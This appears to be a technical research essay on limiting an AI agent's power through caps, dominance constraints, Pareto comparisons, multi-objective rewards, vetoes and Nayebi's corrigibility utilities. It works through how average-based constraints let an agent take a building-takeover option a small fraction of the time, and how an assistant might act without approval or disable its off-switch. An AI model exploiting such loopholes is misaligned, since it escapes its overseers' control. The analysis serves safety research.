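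There may be no best allowed policy. Suppose only N, A and C are available. An even mixture of A and C earns 8 on average, but it is forbidden because its expected values of 5.5, 5 and 5 dominate those of doing nothing. Any mixture that leans slightly towards C is allowed, and it earns more the closer it is to even. The agent can therefore get arbitrarily close to 8 without reaching it.

### The best policy under the strict constraint

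The strict constraint applies to expected values, so the agent can do better than always picking C. Suppose it picks D with probability p and C otherwise. Its expected attainable value for goal 1 is

4(1 − p) + 50p = 4 + 46p,

which stays within the cap of 5 as long as p is at most 1/46. Goal 2 causes no trouble, because both options are below 5. With p = 1/46, the expected task reward is

6 × 45/46 + 100 × 1/46 ≈ 8.04.

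Mixing C with A instead would earn 7.33, and mixing it with B would earn 7.2. D is the best option to mix with C because it adds the most reward per unit of goal 1 it uses up.

*Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, a 2026 paper on sensor networks, proves that when r independent constraints bind, an optimal policy needs to mix at most r + 1 deterministic policies. Here only the cap on goal 1 restricts the agent, so the limit is two, which matches the two options that the best policy mixes.

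Linear programming also produces a price for each cap, called a Lagrange multiplier. If μ_g is the multiplier for goal g, the priced reward of an option is

task reward − Σ μ_g × (attainable value for g − 5).

In the example, μ is about 2.04 for goal 1 and zero for goals 2 and 3, though any multiplier would work for goal 3 because no option changes it. The rewards adjusted by these multipliers are 8.04 for C and D, 5.91 for A, 3.83 for B and 0 for N.

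These multipliers serve the same purpose as the goal weights in AUP. AUP's designer sets equal weights and a penalty strength, while the solver here computes the weights from the caps. Changing the units of a goal therefore does not change the policy. If the designer multiplied the reward function for goal 1 by ten, its multiplier would fall to about 0.2 and the agent would still pick D once in 46 times.

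But the multipliers measure how much task reward the agent would gain if the designer relaxed a cap, not how much anyone thinks each goal matters. For example, raising the cap on goal 1 from 5 to 6 would add about 2.04 to the expected reward. If D's task reward were 1,000 instead of 100, the multiplier would be about 21.6, even if nobody's view of goal 1 had changed.

A designer also could not copy the multiplier into a fixed penalty and expect the same behaviour. The cap fixes the proportion in which the agent mixes C and D, but under a fixed penalty with a multiplier of exactly 94/46, the two tie and the agent has no reason to prefer any particular proportion. With a slightly lower multiplier it would always pick D, and with a slightly higher one it would always pick C.

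The cap also holds regardless of the task reward. If D brought a reward of a million, the agent would still pick it only once in 46 times, whereas a large enough reward always outweighs a penalty. This rigidity led Krakovna and colleagues to prefer penalties in their omelette example.

### A cap on the average allows a gamble

One time in 46, the agent ends up with ten times its baseline ability for goal 1. The other 45 times it loses a little ability, and these small losses offset the rare large gain. If D means that the agent has taken over the building, the constraint permits a takeover about 2% of the time.

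Making D more extreme lowers its probability, but not to zero. If D's attainable value for goal 1 were 5,000, the agent could pick it about once in 5,000 times. The agent can also spread its picks over time. If it faces this choice 46 times in a row, with little discounting, it can pick C 45 times and D once.

Floors have the same weakness. Suppose a designer worried about side effects requires the expected value for each goal to be at least 5. The agent can then pick D ten times out of eleven and A the other time, because A's gain of 1 on goal 2 makes up for ten losses of 0.1. Requiring both a cap and a floor at 5 stops the agent from randomizing, but only because it rules out every policy except doing nothing.

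Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this problem in reinforcement learning with ordinary safety costs. In their example, a policy has no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. They call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within the budget.

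Five standard algorithms, tested on simulated navigation tasks, produced no tail-safe policies. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Many policies also exceeded the budget on average, because with neural networks a Lagrange multiplier doesn't guarantee that the agent meets even the cap it was trained on.

A designer could cap the mean over the worst tenth of outcomes instead of the mean over all outcomes. For goal 1, the worst tenth averages 14 under the mixture of C and D. Lowering that average to 5 would cut the chance of D from 1 in 46 to 1 in 460 and reduce the expected task reward to about 6.2.

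Tail caps didn't always work in the experiments. On navigation tasks crowded with hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint, and task return fell towards zero before the tail came near the budget. On two locomotion tasks, several methods, including an ordinary Lagrangian method trained with a lower budget, brought the tail within the budget and kept a high return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control depends on whether the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. If they are right, tail control would be difficult in the five-option example, where every option with a task reward above 6 breaks the strict cap.

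A designer could also limit each action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the remaining budget into a threshold for the next action, because a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. However, limits on individual actions can also miss unsafe policies. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state but differ in how often they take it.

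### Dominance constraints on distributions of reward

Operations researchers have a well-developed theory of constraints built from partial orders. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2013) studies an agent that maximizes one reward while a second reward must compare well with a benchmark. In the paper's example, an investor keeps trading costs low while the portfolio's returns must compare well with a benchmark such as a market index.

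The comparison uses the whole distribution of z because the mean doesn't measure risk. Choosing one utility function to represent a cautious investor would take a lot of information, so Haskell and Jain require z to be at least as good as the benchmark, Y, for every increasing concave utility function. These functions represent everyone who prefers more to less and dislikes risk. The comparison is a partial order on distributions.

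Checking every such function sounds impossible, but it is enough to compare shortfalls. For every level η in the benchmark's range, the policy must satisfy

E[min(z − η, 0)] ≥ E[min(Y − η, 0)].

Suppose the benchmark yields 3 or 7 with equal probability. It never falls below 3, and it falls short of 7 by 2 on average. A policy that always yields 5 does the same, so it meets both conditions. A policy that yields 1 or 20 with equal probability has a much higher mean but fails because it falls short of 3 by 1 on average.

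Each condition is linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. When there are finitely many states and actions and the benchmark takes finitely many values, the result is an ordinary linear program. There is one multiplier for each level η, and together they form a utility function:

u(z) = Σ μ(η) × min(z − η, 0).

The agent then behaves as if its reward were r + u(z). The solver finds u within the class of cautious utility functions, just as it found the weight of 2.04 on goal 1.

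*Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes the constraint as protection against choosing the wrong utility function, since the solution is at least as good as the benchmark even for the least favourable function in the class. The strict cap on power gives a similar guarantee, because weighted sums with positive weights never contradict a unanimous ranking. If someone later decides that goal 2 matters a thousand times more than goal 1, the agent's expected total still won't have risen.

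To limit power, the designer needs the theory in reverse, with the benchmark as an upper limit. Haskell and Jain give this version for costs:

E[max(z − η, 0)] ≤ E[max(Y − η, 0)].

Let z be the attainable value for goal 1 and let the benchmark be 5 with certainty. The condition at η = 5 then requires the expected excess above 5 to be zero, so the agent can't pick D even once in 46 times and picks C every time. A benchmark with some spread would allow some use of D. If the benchmark were 4 in 99% of cases and 50 in 1%, the agent could pick D 1% of the time. The designer can therefore use the benchmark to set how often a large gain is tolerable, which a cap on the mean can't do.

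Constraining a list of attainable values differs from constraining the distribution of one reward. Haskell and Jain's class of utility functions follows from a general assumption about caution, but someone has to pick the auxiliary goals, and the guarantee covers only those goals and their weighted sums. The second reward, z, is also given in their setting, whereas the agent has to solve a separate planning problem for each goal to find its attainable value.

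The mathematics is also harder for a list of two or more quantities, because no simple family like the shortfalls generates all the increasing concave functions. Haskell and Jain suggest using a smaller family, which makes the constraint weaker. Capping goals one at a time is weak in the same way. Suppose one policy has an even chance of ending with values of 10 and 10 or of 0 and 0 for two goals, and another has an even chance of 10 and 0 or of 0 and 10. Each goal's value has the same distribution under both policies, but only the first policy can leave the agent powerful in both respects at once.

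Haskell and Jain always require dominance in one direction, so their linear program doesn't apply to the lenient constraint, which requires only that dominance be absent.

### An impact budget or an impact penalty?

A designer who already has a single measure of impact can also use it as a constraint. The agent then maximizes task reward among the options with an impact of at most R, instead of maximizing task reward minus λ times impact. With the AUP penalty from the earlier example as the measure, the choices are:

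| Option | Task reward | Impact | Chosen when the budget R is | Chosen when the penalty strength λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 0 | below 2 | above 3.33 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 2 to 3 | never |
| A | 10 | 3 | 3 to 6 | 2.14 to 3.33 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 6 to 45.1 | never |
| D | 100 | 45.1 | 45.1 or more | below 2.14 |

A budget can select any option that a penalty can, as well as some that no penalty can, because the choice under a penalty depends on how much reward each additional unit of impact earns. C earns 3 units of reward per unit of impact, but A earns 3.33, so whenever the penalty is low enough for C to be worth choosing, A is better. No penalty selects B either, because moving from A to B earns 2 more units of reward for 3 more units of impact, which is a worse rate than moving from A to D.

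A designer can raise a budget gradually from zero, just as a designer using AUP can gradually lower λ. Either approach then depends on how far apart the settings are at which a useful option and a dangerous one appear. With a budget, A appears at 3 and D at 45.1, so the designer could double the budget from 1 to 2 to 4 and stop at A, still far below 45.1. With a penalty, the designer has to stop while λ is between 3.33 and 2.14, a factor of only 1.56.

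One argument for the penalty is that it postpones dangerous options. Suppose task rewards lie between 0 and 1, doing nothing has a reward and impact of 0, and λ = 1/R. The agent chooses an option only if its reward is at least its penalty, impact/R. Since rewards are at most 1, the option's impact is at most R. So no option appears at a smaller R than it would with a budget. With the example's rewards divided by 100, D appears at R = 46.8 with the penalty and at R = 45.1 with the budget.

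But the penalty postpones useful options as well, and here it postpones them much more: A appears at 30 instead of 3. The ratio between the two points at which D and A appear is

(impact of D / impact of A − 1) × reward of A / (reward of D − reward of A).

D has 15 times A's impact, but A earns only a tenth of D's reward, so only a narrow range of penalty weights would lead the agent to choose A. The penalty works best when the useful option earns almost as much as the dangerous one.

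The budget loses its advantage if it applies to average impact. Once R exceeds 3, the best policy mixes A with a small chance of D. At R = 4, the agent picks D about 2.4% of the time. It never picks B or C, because a mixture always does better, so it uses the same three options as it would with a penalty.

### When no policy satisfies the constraint

If the baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing, doing nothing always satisfies the strict constraint. With a baseline fixed in the past, even doing nothing can violate it. Suppose the caps come from the starting state, where every attainable value was 5, and a delivery of new tools then raises the attainable value by 2 for every option and every goal. The attainable value for goal 3 is now 7 whatever the agent does, so every policy exceeds that goal's cap of 5.

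Haskell and Jain assume that at least one policy satisfies the constraint. If none did, a solver would report that the problem has no solution. An algorithm that raises a multiplier whenever the agent exceeds a cap would keep raising it indefinitely, and eventually the task reward would hardly affect the agent's choices.

The designer could tell the agent to break the caps by as little as possible, but the partial order doesn't always determine which violation is smallest. After the delivery, C exceeds the caps by 1, 1 and 2, and B exceeds them by 6, 0 and 2. C's violation is smaller on goal 1 but larger on goal 2, so the two are incomparable. To choose between them, someone would have to supply the goal weights that the constraint was supposed to make unnecessary. Updating the caps to the new inaction baseline avoids this problem, but it means accepting whatever ability the delivery has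 already given the agent.

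## What does a Pareto comparison leave for someone else to decide?

Unlike a constraint, a Pareto comparison doesn't need a limit for each goal. It treats task reward and the attainable value for each goal as separate criteria, and removes only the options that another option dominates. Someone or something else has to choose among the rest, which form the Pareto front.

A designer who wants to limit the agent's power prefers a higher task reward and lower attainable values. In the five-option example, the comparison eliminates N, because C earns more and leaves the agent with less power. A, B, C and D remain. D has the highest task reward, C the lowest attainable value for goal 1 and B the lowest for goal 2. A isn't the sole best on any criterion, but it remains because it earns more than C and has a lower attainable value for goal 1 than B or D.

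The comparison rules out only doing nothing and leaves every other option, including D. If the designer were instead worried about side effects and counted higher attainable values as better, only A and D would remain.

### How an agent finds the front

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a list of rewards at each step instead of one number, so the value of a policy is also a list. Here the first entry would be the task reward, and each of the others minus the change in attainable value for one goal. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that such lists only partly order the policies.

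There are two main ways to find several policies. An outer-loop method runs an ordinary learning algorithm many times with different weights on the objectives and collects the resulting policies. An inner-loop method changes the algorithm so that it learns many policies in one run. Pareto Q-learning, for example, keeps a set of value lists for each state and action and discards any list that another dominates.

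The front tends to grow as the designer adds criteria. An option already on the front stays there, unless it was tied with another option on all the old criteria, and previously dominated options can join it. If task reward and goal 2 were the only criteria in the example, the front would contain just B and D. Adding goal 1 brings in A and C.

We can calculate the growth for options that rank independently and at random on each criterion. Sort n options from best to worst on the last criterion. The option in place i survives if none of the i − 1 options ahead of it beats it on all the other criteria. If E(n, m) is the expected size of the front for n options and m criteria, this gives

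E(n, m) = E(1, m − 1)/1 + E(2, m − 1)/2 + … + E(n, m − 1)/n, with E(n, 1) = 1.

For 1,000 options, the results are:

| Criteria | Expected number of options on the front |
|---|---|
| Task reward and 1 goal | 7 |
| Task reward and 3 goals | 76 |
| Task reward and 10 goals | 845 |

With ten goals, the Pareto comparison removes only about 15% of the options, and someone else has to choose among the rest. Correlated goals would leave fewer options, just as they earlier made more pairs of states comparable, but a conflict between task reward and low power would leave more.

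Hayes and colleagues advise against computing the whole front by default, since it is typically too large and may take too much computation to find. They suggest starting with whatever is known about the user's preferences and looking only for policies that could be best for a user with those preferences.

### Why no set of weights selects A

The simplest way to choose from the front is to use a weighted sum. Set the weight on task reward to 1, and let w₁ and w₂ be the weights on goals 1 and 2, neither of them negative. Goal 3 is the same for every option, so we can ignore it. The score of an option is

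task reward − w₁ × (value for goal 1) − w₂ × (value for goal 2).

For A to score at least as high as D, we need

10 − 7w₁ − 6w₂ ≥ 100 − 50w₁ − 4.9w₂, so w₁ ≥ (90 + 1.1w₂)/43.

The right-hand side is never below 90/43, or about 2.09. For A to score at least as high as C, we need

10 − 7w₁ − 6w₂ ≥ 6 − 4w₁ − 4w₂, so w₁ ≤ (4 − 2w₂)/3.

That is never above 4/3, or about 1.33. No weight can meet both conditions, so A never wins. If task reward has no weight, C still beats A as soon as goal 1 or goal 2 has any weight. Each of the other three wins under some weights. D wins if w₁ and w₂ are both 1, C wins if they are 3 and 0, and B wins if they are 2 and 5.

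This is consistent with the earlier result that attainable utility preservation (AUP) selects A when λ is between 2.14 and 3.33, because AUP penalizes C's losses, which count in C's favour here.

A loses under weighted sums because a random mix of C and D does better. If the agent picks D 5% of the time and C otherwise, it earns 10.7 on average, with average attainable values of 6.3, about 4 and 5. This beats A on task reward and on the two goals whose values differ. Once the designer allows random choices and compares averages, A is no longer on the Pareto front. Hayes and colleagues note that, in this setting, mixtures of the policies that linear weights can find are enough to build a Pareto front.

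Whether to accept the gamble depends on what the user cares about. Hayes and colleagues distinguish between applying the user's preferences to the average result of many runs and applying them to the result of each run. Their example of the second case is medical treatment, since patients care about their own outcomes and would probably object to having their medicine picked at random. A designer who judges each outcome separately has a good reason to want A but can't get it from linear weights.

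In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested how much of a Pareto front different methods find in practice. In their first environment, a submarine looks for treasure. Treasures farther away are worth more, but each step carries a penalty of 1. The front has ten solutions, and because of its shape, no linear weights select the ones in the middle, just as none select A.

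Averaged over 10 trials, agents trained with 11 pairs of linear weights found only 2 of the 10 solutions, at the two extremes, while Pareto Q-learning found 9. The linear method still scored 97% of the best possible result on hypervolume, a standard measure of how much of the outcome space the solutions dominate. A method can therefore score well on this measure while missing most of the choices.

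Shah and Jeewa also tried Chebyshev scalarization, a non-linear rule. It combines the best value on each criterion into an ideal point, then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest. In the five-option example, the ideal point has a task reward of 100 and attainable values of 4, 3 and 5. With a weight of 1 on task reward and 20 on each goal, the largest weighted shortfalls are 90 for A, 94 for C, 100 for B and N, and 920 for D, so the rule picks A. As the designer raises the weight on the goals from zero, the choice moves from D to B, then to A, then to C.

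In the submarine environment, though, the Chebyshev rule found only 3 solutions. The rule can pick any of the four remaining options in a single choice, but a learning agent has to apply it step by step and may not reach a Pareto-optimal policy. Hayes and colleagues explain that non-linear rules are awkward for ordinary algorithms because those algorithms assume that rewards add up over time.

In a second environment with three objectives and an unknown front, linear weights did better than the Chebyshev rule. Training with 64 combinations of weights produced at most 14 different solutions for either rule, and there were too many states for Pareto Q-learning to handle. Spreading the weights evenly therefore doesn't guarantee an even spread of solutions, though the exact counts may differ on problems other than these small test worlds.

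### Thresholds for acceptable impact

Another way to choose is to set a threshold for impact, much like the impact budget described earlier. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, gave their agents a separate reward for low impact. It comes from a potential Φ, a number that falls when the agent disturbs its environment:

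impact reward = Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the difference between Φ at the end and Φ at the start, so a disturbance that the agent later undoes adds no net penalty. In one test, an agent could reach its goal in 6 moves by leaving doors open, in 8 by closing them behind it, or in 10 by walking around. The agent loses impact reward when it opens a door and regains it when it closes the door, so the 8-move route is acceptable. The agent also doesn't need to remember its past impact, because the present state determines how far Φ has fallen.

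The other tests involved pushing a box out of the way and carrying bottles that the agent sometimes dropped. The bottles broke in one version, and in another the agent could pick them up again. Vamplew's team judged the agents by a hidden performance score that included side effects missing from the task reward. They compared an ordinary single-objective agent with several that used thresholded lexicographic rules. One such rule first brings impact to the threshold and then maximizes task reward. Another sets a threshold for every objective before maximizing any of them. (Without a threshold, the first rule becomes strict priority for low impact, for which Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) provide learning algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.)

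The threshold rules could find policies that balanced the task against its side effects. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley add in a later essay, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, that tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely was much harder and slower on some of these problems.

But the threshold agents sometimes stopped doing anything useful during training. A learning agent explores by making some random moves, which add to the risk of an accident when it is holding fragile bottles. Every action that would finish the task could then appear to breach the threshold, so the agent did nothing productive until it explored less.

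The team also found that these rules work poorly when value estimates are noisy. Suppose the designer of the five-option example sets thresholds of 7 for goal 1 and 6 for goal 2. The agent picks A, which earns the most among the options that stay within both. If it overestimates A's value for goal 1 as 7.1, A exceeds the threshold and the agent switches to C. With a weighted sum, the same error would change A's score by only a tenth of the weight on goal 1. A later paper by Vamplew's group, *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), treats sensitivity to overestimation as a general problem for value-based multi-objective methods.

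Under a threshold rule, whoever sets the threshold makes the final choice. A threshold of 5 for goal 1 selects C, 7 selects A, and 9 selects B. A threshold is easier to discuss than a weight because it refers to an ability the agent would have, but the designer still has to know which abilities are tolerable.

### Soft maximin

Maximin judges an option by its worst criterion, so it ignores everything else the option offers. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, looked for a less rigid rule that has no threshold. They apply a curve to each criterion before adding up the results, so that losses count for much more than gains. Their most successful curve is

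f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

A gain of 3 adds about 1.4 to the score, while a loss of 3 subtracts about 19.

In the five-option example, let x be the task reward for the first criterion and 5 minus the attainable value for each of the others. The total scores are 3.3 for C, 0 for N, −5.7 for A and −49.9 for B. D raises the attainable value for goal 1 by 45, which brings its score to about −3.5 × 10¹⁹, and no realistic task reward could offset that.

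The scores depend heavily on units. Smith and colleagues allow a scaling factor for each criterion but left it at 1 in their experiments. If the designer multiplies x by 0.1 for goal 1 and 0.01 for goal 2, the scores become 2.17 for A, 2.09 for B and 2.05 for C, and the agent picks A. So soft maximin can find compromises that linear weights miss, but whoever sets the curve and the scaling factors decides which compromise it finds.

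Smith and colleagues tested their curves in the environments that Vamplew's team had used, training each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeating each test 100 times. When the bottles could break, agents using the curve above learned faster than those using the threshold rule. A threshold agent gets little credit for progress on the task until it has dealt with impact, whereas a soft-maximin agent gets some credit for progress on either. By the end of training, the two kinds of agent did about equally well in three of the four environments, and the threshold agents did better at pushing the box. The main advantage of soft maximin was therefore that agents made fewer mistakes while learning, which matters if an agent has to learn in the real world.

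### Meeting targets instead of maximizing

Weights, thresholds and curves all leave the agent maximizing something. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that only has to meet a target. The user specifies a region of acceptable results, called an aspiration set, and the agent chooses a policy whose expected totals fall inside it. For example, a user might ask for 10 pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The shape of the region determines which trade-offs are acceptable, so the agent never combines the criteria into one score.

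The method assumes a known model of the environment, finitely many states and no way of returning to an earlier state. If there are d criteria, the agent first finds d + 1 reference policies whose results surround a point in the target region. At each step, it can consider any action and then balance it against others so that the expected totals stay on target. After seeing what happened, it works out a new target for the remaining steps. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent can always keep its target feasible if the original target was feasible. The computation at each step grows only polynomially with the number of criteria.

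Usually many policies meet the target, so the agent can choose among them with safety in mind. The paper suggests avoiding side effects, staying close to a default policy learned from people, or avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. The last of these is loosely related to limiting power. The agent shouldn't fully optimize these criteria, because the method is meant to prevent extreme optimization, so it picks randomly, favouring actions that score well on them. Dima and colleagues argue that choosing randomly among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, since a random action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way.

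Because the targets apply to expected totals, the agent can still meet them with the gamble. Suppose the user asks for an expected task reward of exactly 10 in the five-option example. A always gives 10, but picking D with probability 4/94 and C otherwise also gives 10 on average. The agent therefore needs another reason to avoid D. One of the paper's suggestions is to prefer low variance, which would work here because the variance of the task reward is 0 for A and 360 for the gamble. The user could also include attainable values in the target, but averaging them would again allow some chance of D.

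With this method, the user has to describe an acceptable region in advance, and the safety measures and chance determine the rest. Describing a region may be easier than supplying exact weights, but the user still has to judge how much of each ability to accept.

### Is a single reward enough?

All these methods keep several criteria separate for longer than an ordinary reward does. Some researchers think this is unnecessary. *Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton) proposes that maximizing reward in a rich enough environment can account for intelligence and all its abilities. For instance, an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help.

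They argue, as quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also prefer a general method because a solution to the general problem of maximizing reward would also solve its special cases, whereas a solution designed for multiple objectives usually wouldn't generalize. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley reply that the multi-objective problem is the more general one, because a single reward is a list with one entry. They were also alarmed by the pebble example, which reminded them of the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

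Their technical argument begins with the limits of weighted sums. A non-linear score can avoid these limits, but it often can't be calculated until the task ends. For example, if the agent has to keep its total impact below a threshold, a later action may undo an earlier breach. A designer who uses a single reward then has to withhold it until the end, which slows learning.

The agent may also have to remember its accumulated rewards. An agent that has already used most of its impact allowance should act more cautiously than one that has used none, even in the same state. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out exceptions, such as fully deterministic environments and tasks that give rewards only at the end. They add that an algorithm like multi-objective Q-learning may need the accumulated rewards even in a deterministic environment, because it uses them to choose actions.

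These arguments are about how easily an agent can learn. They don't show that a single reward can't express the right choice. In the five-option example, a designer could use the Chebyshev score as the reward and an ordinary agent would pick A, so the example counts against linear weights but not against single rewards in general.

The stronger objection is that people may change their minds about the weights. An agent trained on one combined reward has learned to maximize only that combination, so it needs more training when the weights change. An agent that has learned the whole front can switch from A to C immediately. It can also explain its choices in terms of each objective. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that destroys a vase. An agent with a single reward can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. An agent that tracks objectives separately could report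 that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then tell whether the robot had misjudged the risk or given the dog too much weight.

Hayes and colleagues add that whoever writes a combined reward is guessing at other people's preferences. They argue that when a reservoir can supply farms, generate power or prevent floods, engineers shouldn't decide the balance among these uses by adjusting numbers in the reward until the result looks acceptable.

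Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley concede that multi-objective learning generally takes more computation than single-objective learning, that the gap grows as objectives are added, and that its algorithms are less mature. They also accept that their agents still convert the list of values into a single number to act. But these agents do the conversion themselves and keep the separate values, whereas a single-objective agent receives a reward that has already been combined.

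One commenter on the essay asked what a Pareto comparison offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. For a power regularizer, the main benefit is that the designer can see the options before setting the weights. But the designer, or someone else, still has to decide how much power over goal 1 to let the agent have in exchange for a higher task reward.

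## What happens when the ordering is used as a veto?

A veto rule excludes an action regardless of its task reward, and the agent takes the highest-reward action remaining. A cap on expected values let the agent pick D one time in 46. A veto applies to each action separately, so the agent can never pick D if the rule forbids it.

To limit the agent's power, a designer could block an action if it raises attainable value, compared with doing nothing, for every goal, for any goal, or for at least k of the n goals. In the five-option example, these rules have the following effects:

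| Block an action if attainable value rises | Options blocked | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|
| for all 3 goals | none | D |
| for at least 2 goals | A | D |
| for any goal | A, B, D | C |
| for any goal by more than 3 units | B, D | A |

The all-goal rule blocks nothing here because no option changes goal 3. The 2-of-3 rule blocks A, which makes two small gains, but allows D, which makes one enormous gain, because it counts gains regardless of their size. The any-goal rule blocks D, but it leaves only C and N, as does the strict constraint applied to one option at a time.

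### How often the rules block an action

Suppose there are ten goals, and each value is equally likely to rise or fall. The table shows the share of changes each rule blocks when the goals are independent, and when each goal instead follows an overall direction with probability 0.9, as in the earlier calculation.

| Rises needed for a veto | Blocked, independent goals | Blocked, correlated goals |
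|---|---|---|
| 1 (any goal) | 99.9% | 83% |
| 3 | 95% | 54% |
| 6 | 38% | 50% |
| 8 | 5% | 46% |
| 10 (every goal) | 0.1% | 17% |

As with the lenient and strict constraints, when goals are independent, the all-goal rule blocks 1 change in 1,024 and the any-goal rule allows only 1 in 1,024. Under the any-goal rule, an agent with 20 such actions would be left with only inaction about 98% of the time. The choice of k therefore matters a great deal when goals are independent. When goals are correlated, any k from 3 to 8 blocks roughly half of all changes, mostly those whose overall direction is up.

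The any-goal rule is also very sensitive to estimation errors. If an action affects none of the ten goals, but each estimate is independently slightly too high or too low with equal chance, at least one goal will appear to rise in 1,023 cases out of 1,024.

### Tolerances and units

A tolerance deals with small errors by ignoring small rises. With a tolerance of 3 units, the any-goal rule still blocks B and D, which gain 4 and 45 on goal 1, but it allows A, whose gains are 2 and 1. The agent then picks A, which no weighted sum could select in the Pareto comparison. Any tolerance from 2 to just under 4 has the same result. From 4 to just under 45 the agent picks B, and from 45 it picks D.

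But "3 units" has to be comparable across goals. If the designer multiplies the reward function for goal 2 by ten, A's gain on that goal becomes 10, and the agent goes back to C. If the designer instead divides the reward function for goal 1 by 100, D's gain on that goal becomes 0.45, and the agent picks D. Setting one tolerance for all goals requires deciding how much of goal 1 is worth a given amount of goal 2, a decision the partial order had made unnecessary.

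A percentage tolerance only partly solves this. If the rule blocks rises of more than 50%, it allows A (40% and 20%) and blocks B (80%) and D (900%), whatever the units. But suppose the reward function for goal 1 also gives 1 at every step, forever, no matter what the agent does. With γ = 0.99, this adds 100 to every attainable value for goal 1 without changing the best policy. D then raises the value from 105 to 150, which is 43% and within the tolerance, so the agent picks D.

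Tolerances can also add up over time. If each action is allowed to raise a goal by 3 units compared with doing nothing at that moment, 15 actions could take goal 1 from 5 to 50, the level D would have reached in one step.

### Priority works like a veto

An agent can enforce a veto by masking, or deleting forbidden actions from its list before it chooses. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes two alternatives from work on safe reinforcement learning, replacing a forbidden action with another one or projecting it onto the permitted set. It also notes that changing the agent's values can enforce a prohibition, as long as every forbidden action ranks below the best permitted one. In the example, a penalty of more than 94 on D would put it below C. A fixed penalty can therefore replace a veto only if task rewards have a known limit.

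Lexicographic priority ranks options by one criterion and uses the next only to break ties. The top criterion therefore vetoes every option that isn't the best on it, however well that option does on the others. At least one option always remains, because each is compared with the best available option rather than a fixed limit.

A designer could rank the goals by priority. If lower attainable values are better and goal 1 comes first, the agent picks C. If goal 2 comes first, it picks B. Such a ranking never contradicts dominance, because a state that dominates another is better on the first goal where they differ. But when two states are incomparable, the agent chooses between them using only the first goal on which they differ.

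The partial order can also serve as the top criterion without any ranking of goals. The agent first discards every option that dominates another in power, then picks the remaining option with the highest task reward. Here B and C remain, and the agent picks B. This method needs no weights, but it lets task reward decide between incomparable options. The influence of task reward grows with the number of goals, because more options then remain after the first step.

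### Nayebi's five utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses priority to keep an AI assistant corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. The assistant plays an off-switch game with a person. It can wait for the person's approval, switch itself off, or act without asking, which disables the switch. Each player may know only part of the state of the world.

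The assistant has five utilities, in order of priority:

| Utility | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| Switch access | minus the change in the probability that the off-switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | minus the average change across the auxiliary goals |
| Task | any number between −B and B |

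It maximizes a weighted sum of these, with weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order. Gaps between the weights enforce the priority:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

where c is the size of the smallest impact above zero. If B = 10 and c = 0.1, for example, the weights 500, 400, 310, 300 and 1 are enough. The smallest impact then costs 30 points, while the task utility can improve by at most 20. So the design is a penalty strong enough to act as a veto, and the assistant still maximizes a single number.

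Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, has no impact on the auxiliary goals and only then pursues the task. In a revised abstract, Nayebi calls this the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. The proof assumes that the task utility has a known bound and that impacts can't be arbitrarily small, because otherwise α₄ would have to be infinite. It also assumes that a waiting assistant can always find a truthful message that brings its impact to zero, which seems unlikely if the approved task itself changes something an auxiliary goal measures.

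A further theorem allows for errors. With the weights above, the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has an impact is at most

0.12 × (planning error + 4 × error in the combined utility).

Errors in the top utilities matter most because those utilities have the largest weights. If the learned deference score is off by 0.001, the combined utility is off by 0.5, and the bound on failure rises to 24%.

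The guarantee is much weaker over several rounds. The assistant must not gain more in later rounds than it loses by misbehaving now, and choosing the weights is enough to ensure this only if γ is small (below 1/3 when c = 1, and below about 0.05 when c = 0.1). For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards. The bound on failure also grows with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.3, the bound for ten rounds is about 73,000 times the bound for one, so it is informative only if errors are tiny.

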